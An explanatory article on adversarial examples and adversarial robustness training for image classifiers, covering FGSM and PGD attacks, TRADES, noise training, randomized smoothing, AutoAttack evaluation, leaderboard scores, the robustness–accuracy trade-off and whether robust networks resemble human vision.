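# Adversarial robustness training and how closely neural networks resemble human perception

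## Adversarial examples and the ways a network can resemble a human observer

Adversarial training trains neural networks to keep their answers when someone slightly alters the input. Researchers developed it as a defence, because an image classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary photographs can still give a wrong answer after a change that people can barely see. The method soon attracted wider interest because people do not make these mistakes, so a network trained to avoid them might process images in a more human way. Whether it does depends partly on what "more human" means, since researchers have measured several different things under that name.

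A neural network that classifies images takes each image as a list of numbers, x, and returns a probability p(c | x) for each class c. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of tiny pictures, are 32 pixels square, or 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, commonly take images 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on) and ImageNet has a thousand. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights over many labelled images to make the correct label more probable, and it uses no information about human vision apart from the labels.

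### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the seemingly safe assumption that an image very close to a correctly classified one will get the same label. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They could not compute the exact minimum for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical method. The method found a change that produced the wrong label for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

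Ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain the result. When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly, but adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness was also not specific to one training run. When Szegedy and colleagues tested images made to defeat one of their six digit classifiers on the other five, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

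Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the way many small changes add up in a weighted sum. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn. Because an image has thousands of inputs, this increase can be large even when ε is small. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The paper argues that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums to have the same vulnerability.

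The same reasoning gave them a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error (its loss, J) responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that makes the error worse:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and η is the resulting change. With ε at 0.25, a type of network that misread about 1% of unaltered black-and-white digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, which people can still read.

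### Threat models and accuracy

Calling a network robust means little unless one specifies what it withstands. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. They advise assuming that the adversary knows everything about the network, since a defence that relies on secrecy is a poor one. The adversary's capabilities are the changes it may make to the input, and most research allows any change δ whose size is at most a fixed perturbation bound, ε.

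Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes in the image, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The usual ℓ∞ bounds have a denominator of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 of the range. A bound of 8/255 lets an adversary raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A bound of 4/255 allows half that shift, about 1.6%, but under either bound the adversary can change every pixel at once.

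An ℓ2 bound instead limits the combined size of the changes to all values. With a bound of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the adversary could change a single value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each. A change that used the full 8/255 everywhere would have an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so the ℓ2 bound of 0.5 is much tighter overall.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the public leaderboard that most of the field now uses. It fixes the bounds at 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, values that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should not change. It reports two figures for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Calculating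 this exactly is intractable even for very small networks, so researchers run strong attacks on the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run one after another. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack can lower it.

A standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best robust networks on the leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. The top CIFAR-10 network reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the top ImageNet network reaches 78.80% and 62.12% at 4/255.

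All of this concerns attacks that stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound, which real adversaries need not do. Carlini and colleagues state that robustness within such a bound does not imply robustness to more realistic threats. They defend the bounds because these are precise enough to test, and because a network that fails against bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

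### The argument from robustness to human-likeness

Besides studying adversarial examples for security, Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of how much machines differ from people. An adversary can reduce a classifier to random guessing even when it is normally more accurate than people, which suggests that people and classifiers reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways. One might therefore hope that making classifiers robust would also make them decide somewhat more like people.

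Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave an early statement of the argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People are unmoved by changes within the perturbation bound.
2. A network trained to be unmoved by the same changes must use what people use.
3. So robust training should make networks more human-like.

They concluded that "robust models will be more aligned with human vision than standard models". Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, put the second step more cautiously. They describe robust training as a prior, a preference that the designer builds into what the network learns. If the designer trains the network to ignore changes that people ignore, it will share more invariances with people and so is "encouraged to use similar features". Designers had long built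 in a similar preference by making networks tolerate shifts in an object's position.

The first premise, that people are unmoved by the changes, is nearly true at the usual bounds. It is trivially true for changes smaller than one level, because the image file cannot record them, but it needs evidence for changes of eight levels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their best CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and showed people the 2,629 images (out of 10,000) that the network got wrong. The raters identified roughly 64% of them, about 25 points worse than they did on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would identify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Some of the attacked images no longer showed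 anything clearly, and others looked like a different class. The raters were three members of the research team, so the 90% is a rough estimate, but the result shows that the premise has exceptions even at a standard bound.

The second premise is the disputed one. Indifference to small pixel changes is only one property of human vision, and a network might acquire it in ways that have little to do with how people see. Robust training also constrains the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of natural images. As Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, it gives no direct guidance on where the boundaries between categories should lie further out. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that robust training changed their networks' behaviour far outside those neighbourhoods, including on images from classes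 that the networks had never trained on. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on how far a local constraint shapes everything else the network does, which is an empirical question.

For some years the evidence was limited. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) repeats the argument with approval but adds that claims of human alignment rested mostly on researchers looking at visualisations of the networks' internals. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared robustness with measures of human alignment across vision systems and found the two "not always correlated". Some individual benchmarks did correlate strongly with robust accuracy, particularly those that test whether a network relies more on texture or shape.

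### Six senses of resemblance

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "human-like", which covers at least six separate comparisons.

| Sense | What a match would mean |
|---|---|
| Features | The network bases its answers on the same properties of the image as people do, such as an object's shape. |
| Directions of change (gradients) | Shifting the pixels in the direction that raises a class's score fastest makes the image look more like that class to people. |
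| Invariances | Images that produce the same response in the network also look the same to people. |
| Sensitivities | Small changes that alter the network's answer also alter what people see. |
| Category judgments and errors | The network and people give the same labels, and go wrong on the same images. |
| Internal responses | Activity inside the network predicts activity recorded in a brain. |

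Robust training is directly relevant to very little of this table. It teaches the network to ignore changes that people ignore, but this doesn't establish whether people ignore everything the network ignores. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) makes this distinction between giving a model one human invariance and examining the invariances it has already learned.

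A classifier can be very stable under small changes and still fail to match human category judgments and invariances. A hypothetical classifier might use only the average colour of a photograph, labelling mostly blue pictures as airplanes and mostly green ones as frogs. An adversary who can move each value by at most 8 levels cannot move the average by more than 8 levels, so the classifier's answer can change only for pictures close to a dividing line. But it would also call a green truck a frog, and scrambling all the pixels would not change its answer.

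### Scoring agreement with people

A percentage of agreement can be interpreted only alongside the score that guessing would earn and the best score that any model could earn. Reznik and colleagues provide a clear example of both. They showed each image to ten people, who chose between two category labels, and took the network's choice to be whichever of the two classes it scored higher. They counted each match with a person's answer as 1 and each mismatch as 0, then averaged first within each person and then across people.

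With two labels to choose from, the chance level is 50%. It can be much higher in other designs. Suppose a researcher tests whether a network and a person are right and wrong on the same images, and each is right on 90% of them. Even if their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Researchers comparing errors have to account for this chance agreement.

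The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is below 100% because people disagree with one another. If seven people say "lion" and three say "golden retriever", a model that gives one answer per image can match at most seven of the ten. Reznik and colleagues give a lower and an upper estimate of the ceiling. For the lower estimate, they predict each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. For the upper one, they use the majority of all ten, which gives the prediction a slight unfair advantage because it includes the answer being predicted. With ten judges, the two estimates differ only on images that split people evenly. The lower estimate scores 0 on these images because most of the other nine always disagree with the person being predicted, while the upper estimate counts the tie as a half.

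In the experiment, the lower estimate was between 85.0% and 86.8%, which means people agreed well about what they saw. Four robust networks scored between 48.6% and 51.3% when each was tested on images designed to make it disagree with another of the four.

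## How networks are trained to withstand adversarial and random perturbations

The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues compared with people were all trained with adversarial training, the method used to train most robust image classifiers. An attack alters each image before the network learns from it. Noise training, which alters the images at random instead, takes less compute but protects far less well against adversarial attacks.

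### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an adversary could cause within the perturbation bound:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

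L is the loss, E is the average over images, and the other symbols are as before. The maximum describes an attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The minimum describes training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that change. If the loss stays small at the maximum, no permitted change can fool the network. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates both.

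Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the maximum. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8 levels and seven attack steps of 2 levels each.

1. The attack picks a random start point within the bound, shifting every value in the image by some amount between −8 and +8 levels. A value of 120 might start at 125.
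2. It takes a gradient step, moving every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The value goes from 125 to 127.
3. A projection brings the image back within the bound. If the next gradient step takes the value to 129, which is 9 levels from the original, the projection returns it to 128. It also returns any value below 0 or above 255 to the legal range.
4. After seven gradient steps, each with its projection, the training program updates the weights. It computes how the loss on the altered image responds to each weight, still using the original label, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

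A single formula covers the gradient step and the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Training goes through the whole collection many times, and each image gets a new random start point on every visit.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds, because common network units are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Still, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

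They also tested how good the approximate maximum was. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random start points. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse changes, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too.

### The norm, the bound and the number of steps

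The norm determines which changes the network learns to resist, and it affects both the gradient step and the projection. Under an ℓ∞ bound, each step changes every input value by the same amount, and the projection limits each value separately. Under an ℓ2 bound, the step follows the gradient, so the values that most influence the loss change the most. If the total change exceeds the bound, the projection scales it down proportionally.

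The bound sets how large a change the network must tolerate. The networks trained by Mądry and colleagues withstood perturbations up to the bound used in training, but their digit classifier's accuracy fell sharply soon above it. Larger bounds also make the task harder, and above 0.5 under ℓ∞ it becomes impossible, since an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Some small networks that could learn digits by standard training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Larger networks performed better, although adversarial training still lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images.

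The number of attack steps determines how close the attack comes to the true maximum, and these steps account for most of the computation in training. Each one requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the pixels, which is about as much work as a weight update in standard training. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation, or 8 times for the seven steps above and 11 times for ten. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that the usual slowdown is more than tenfold. The extra computation matters more for ImageNet, because its images contain 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and the networks that Reznik and colleagues used had trained with only three steps.

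Training on single-step attacks takes the least computation, but networks can learn to resist only those attacks and remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues found that training on the fast gradient sign method at larger bounds gave no robustness against PGD. Researchers now call a sudden collapse of this kind catastrophic overfitting and are still looking for ways to prevent it without much extra computation. *SORA* (2026) reports that one single-step method, N-FGSM, produced a classifier of tissue images with 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% robust accuracy.

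*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs, and a small network trained this way reached an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The only method that scored higher in that comparison used several attack steps and needed several times as much compute.

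### TRADES

The min-max loss uses only altered images, so it offers no direct way to choose between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. Zhang and colleagues separated the two. A robust classifier can fail on an image in either of two ways: it may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but change its answer somewhere within the bound. They called the share of images in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error:

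robust error = natural error + boundary error

The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error under that attack was 41.5%, so most of its failures were on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

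L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output on the unaltered image, f(x), with its output on the altered one, f(x′), and penalises any difference. In the usual version, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities:

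Σ p(c | x′) · log( p(c | x′) / p(c | x) ), summed over the classes c

This is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a two-class network gives 90% and 10% on the original image and 50% each on the altered one, the value is about 0.51.

The attack in TRADES therefore searches for the change to the image that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original, whether or not the original output was correct. The gradient is zero at the original image, where the two outputs are identical, so the attack starts from the original plus a tiny amount of random noise. The second term also needs no label, so researchers can use unlabelled images to train for robustness.

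The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a small CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation bound of 0.031 (about 8/255) and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from the first increases in the weight. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.04% under attack for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues.

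### Noise training

Noise training adds random noise to each image instead of computing an attack. The training program draws a separate number for every pixel value, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that value. It then trains the network on the noisy image with the original label. This takes about as long as standard training, because drawing random numbers takes almost no time.

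The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains why training on random noise does little against an adversary. An example shows how much the effects of adversarial and random perturbations differ. Suppose a classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image by multiplying each of its 3,072 values by 0.01 and adding up the results, plus a constant. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose also that a perturbation can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

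An adversary who wants to lower the score reduces every value by the full 0.031. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00031, but together they lower it by about 0.96. In general, the worst-case shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values (30.72 here).

If each value instead moves by 0.031 in a direction chosen by coin toss, the changes mostly cancel. The typical shift, measured by its standard deviation, is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here about 0.554. That gives a shift of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the adversary's. The ratio is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image. For an ImageNet image with equal weights, it would be about 388.

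Suppose a picture of a cat has a score of 0.2. Under the random changes, its score stays close to 0.2 and would have to shift by more than eleven standard deviations to cross zero. The noisy image therefore produces almost the same loss as the original, so training with noise changes the weights very little in response. The adversary can lower the score to about −0.76, and needs less than 2 of the permitted 8 levels to change the answer. Adversarial training includes this failure in the loss, which pushes the weights towards values that make the network less vulnerable to the adversary's changes.

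Making the noise stronger helps only up to a point. Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.74 to shift this score as much as the adversary does. The whole range from black to white is 1, so noise that strong would leave very little of the picture visible.

Experiments on real networks, which are not single weighted sums, are consistent with the calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that, like TRADES, penalises differences between a network's outputs on an original and an altered image, but alters the image with Gaussian noise. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under PGD at 0.031. Noise training makes a network stable under random changes but not robust to an adversary, so it is a useful comparison when researchers ask which kind of stability makes networks more human-like.

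### Randomized smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against an adversary if it is much larger than the changes it guards against, and if the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. This is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if someone added fresh Gaussian noise to the image again and again:

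g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ

They trained f on images with noise of the same σ. A standard network, trained on almost nothing like the noisy copies, would often misclassify them.

The guarantee follows from how the noisy copies overlap. If an adversary changes x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds lie mostly in the same place, so the vote can change only a little. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible change. Suppose f chooses the leading class for a share p of the noisy copies. Whatever kind of classifier f is, its share after the change is at least

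Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The leading class is certain to keep its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is true whenever the ℓ2 size of δ is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and a leading class whose vote share p is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the certified radius R is 0.5. The vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different prediction.

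Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class, then another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. If that value is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it returns no answer. A certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, that value stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to roughly four times σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, while predicting its class from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

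With noise of σ = 0.25, 49% of ImageNet test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best figure was 12%, using σ = 1. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, and clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. It guarantees that the prediction will stay the same, which helps only when the prediction is correct. The guarantee covers changes within a given ℓ2 radius. At a radius of 0.5, an adversary who changes every value in an ImageNet image equally can move each one by only about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale, while the standard ℓ∞ bound for ImageNet allows 4 levels.

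Smoothing does not always make a classifier more robust, as the weighted sum from the previous example shows. The noise cancels out in the vote, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answers as the original. The certified radius for the cat picture is its distance from the dividing line, 0.2/0.554, or about 0.36. The adversary's full change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, far outside this radius, and still succeeds. Smoothing does change a neural network's answers, and Cohen and colleagues found that their smoothed classifiers were much more robust than a standard network of the same design.

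### Checking robustness

Most robust networks have no certificates, so their measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly they have been attacked. Many published defences have looked strong only because the attack failed for a technical reason. A common one is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads the attack to adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains how a network can appear robust by accident. A network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct class leads the next by 2 points, and someone multiplies all the scores by 100. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every possible image, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the lead is now 200 points,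 and the runner-up's probability is around e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and a test with PGD alone would report almost no successful attacks.

Croce and Hein found networks with this problem among published defences. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under a PGD attack with the usual loss, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under a wider set of attacks. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.48% to zero.

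Their remedy was AutoAttack, whose four attacks fail in different circumstances:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best altered image found so far.
- A second version of PGD replaces the usual loss with a ratio. It divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 makes no difference.
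- The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where the PGD attacks look for the most damaging change within the bound.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Its settings don't need to be tuned for each network, which removes another common source of inflated scores. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. Adversarially trained networks generally had much smaller drops. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the larger TRADES network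 from 56.43% to 53.08%, which supports the conjecture that networks that resist PGD also resist other attacks.

No single attack in the set would have been enough. On at least one network, the first version of PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 89 points compared with the best attack, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. The second version of PGD was the most dependable, and its largest error was under 12 points.

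On the RobustBench leaderboard, Croce and colleagues exclude three types of network that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result may be unreliable. For the remaining networks, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design to exploit the weaknesses of one defence, and shows the lowest robust accuracy found.

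### The leading scores in late 2026

MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 still has the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, the 75.28% that Bunzel lists. The 98 networks that Bunzel counts in this category average only 53.44%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, but that network's robust accuracy is about 1.6 points lower than MeanSparse's.

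On ImageNet, the top score is still 62.12%, and the 30 networks on the leaderboard average 46.69%. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for one of their four networks, a Swin-L, but they measured it on a random sample of 1,000 images. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the result does not establish a new record.

On CIFAR-10, the record accuracy under attack rose from the 2017 network's 44.04% to 66.56% in 2021. It has risen further since, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

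## What robust training costs in accuracy on ordinary images

Robust networks usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than standard networks do. The cost is the clean accuracy of a standard network minus the clean accuracy of a robust network of the same design, trained on the same images. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they use the name for three different claims:

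- Current methods of robust training lower clean accuracy in practice.
- With limited data or a small network, every training method must give up some clean accuracy to gain robustness.
- Even with unlimited data and a network of any size, no classifier can combine the highest clean accuracy with high robust accuracy.

There is plenty of evidence that robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images in practice. Whether this loss is unavoidable in principle matters more for the comparison with people, who seem to be both accurate and robust.

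### The cost in practice

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends heavily on the perturbation bound used in training. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained one network architecture on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ bounds and attacked each trained network with ten steps of PGD.

| Bound in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
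|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 47.37% |

Training at 1 or 2 levels did not lower accuracy on ordinary images, but it gave little protection against changes of 8 levels. Training at 8 levels lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Accuracy fell further in other experiments at about the same bound. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a fall from 93.81% to 83.51%.

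How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that robust training at a bound of 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy, which went from 99.20% to 99.31%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad animal classes, adversarial training at a bound of just over one level lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks to tell bird species apart, and accuracy fell by 11 points at the largest of three small bounds (81.12% to 70.02%). Telling similar species apart may depend on details that networks learn to ignore during robust training, though these experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

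Reznik and colleagues list the accuracy of their four robust networks on a sample of 1,000 images from the full ImageNet collection, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Robust network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

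The list has no standard networks of the same designs, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost to robust training. It shows that clean and robust accuracy can rise together from one design to another. Swin-L beats ResNet-101 by 8.7 points on clean images and by 20.1 under attack, partly because it is larger and had a longer training schedule with stronger data augmentation. The trade-off appears when researchers keep the design and data fixed and change only how much robustness they train for.

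### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to y times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

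If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d, or 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, or 0.01, so the noise has to move the average by more than three standard deviations to flip its sign.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by ε = 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, the adversary lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves each one's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign.

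| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

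When p is 95%, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor comes from inputs whose strong feature and weak features indicate opposite labels. About 5% of clean inputs have this conflict, and in nearly all of them the weak features are right. After the attack, about 95% of inputs have it, and the strong feature is right. A classifier cannot distinguish the attacked inputs from the clean ones, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of these conflicts, it loses 1 point of clean accuracy and gains 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of how the inputs arise.

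The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and score 100% with or without an attack. Second, the adversary can move every weak feature by twice its mean, which is far enough to imitate the opposite class.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that such an adversary changes the true label. In the example above, the strong feature of a typical attacked input with original label +1 favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features together favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Without an attack, nearly every input with these features has the label −1, so anyone who knew how the inputs arise would answer −1.

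The objection would be sound if the data alone determined the true label, but in image classification people determine it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may owe some of their accuracy to brittle features that people ignore, and point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks. If photographs do contain weak patterns that predict the label but that people don't use, an attack could reverse those patterns while people still saw the original object. A network trained to ignore the patterns would then lose the accuracy they provided.

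### The distance between real classes

Yang and colleagues tested whether real images are as hard to separate as the inputs in this task. For each image in four collections, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Collection | Usual bound ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
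| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, even the two closest training images from different classes differ by 54 levels in at least one pixel value, while the adversary may change each pixel value by only 8. Distances between test and training images were slightly larger in all four collections.

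If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r by assigning each image to the class of the nearest possible image. Such a change leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the normal distributions of the two classes overlap, so no such gap exists.

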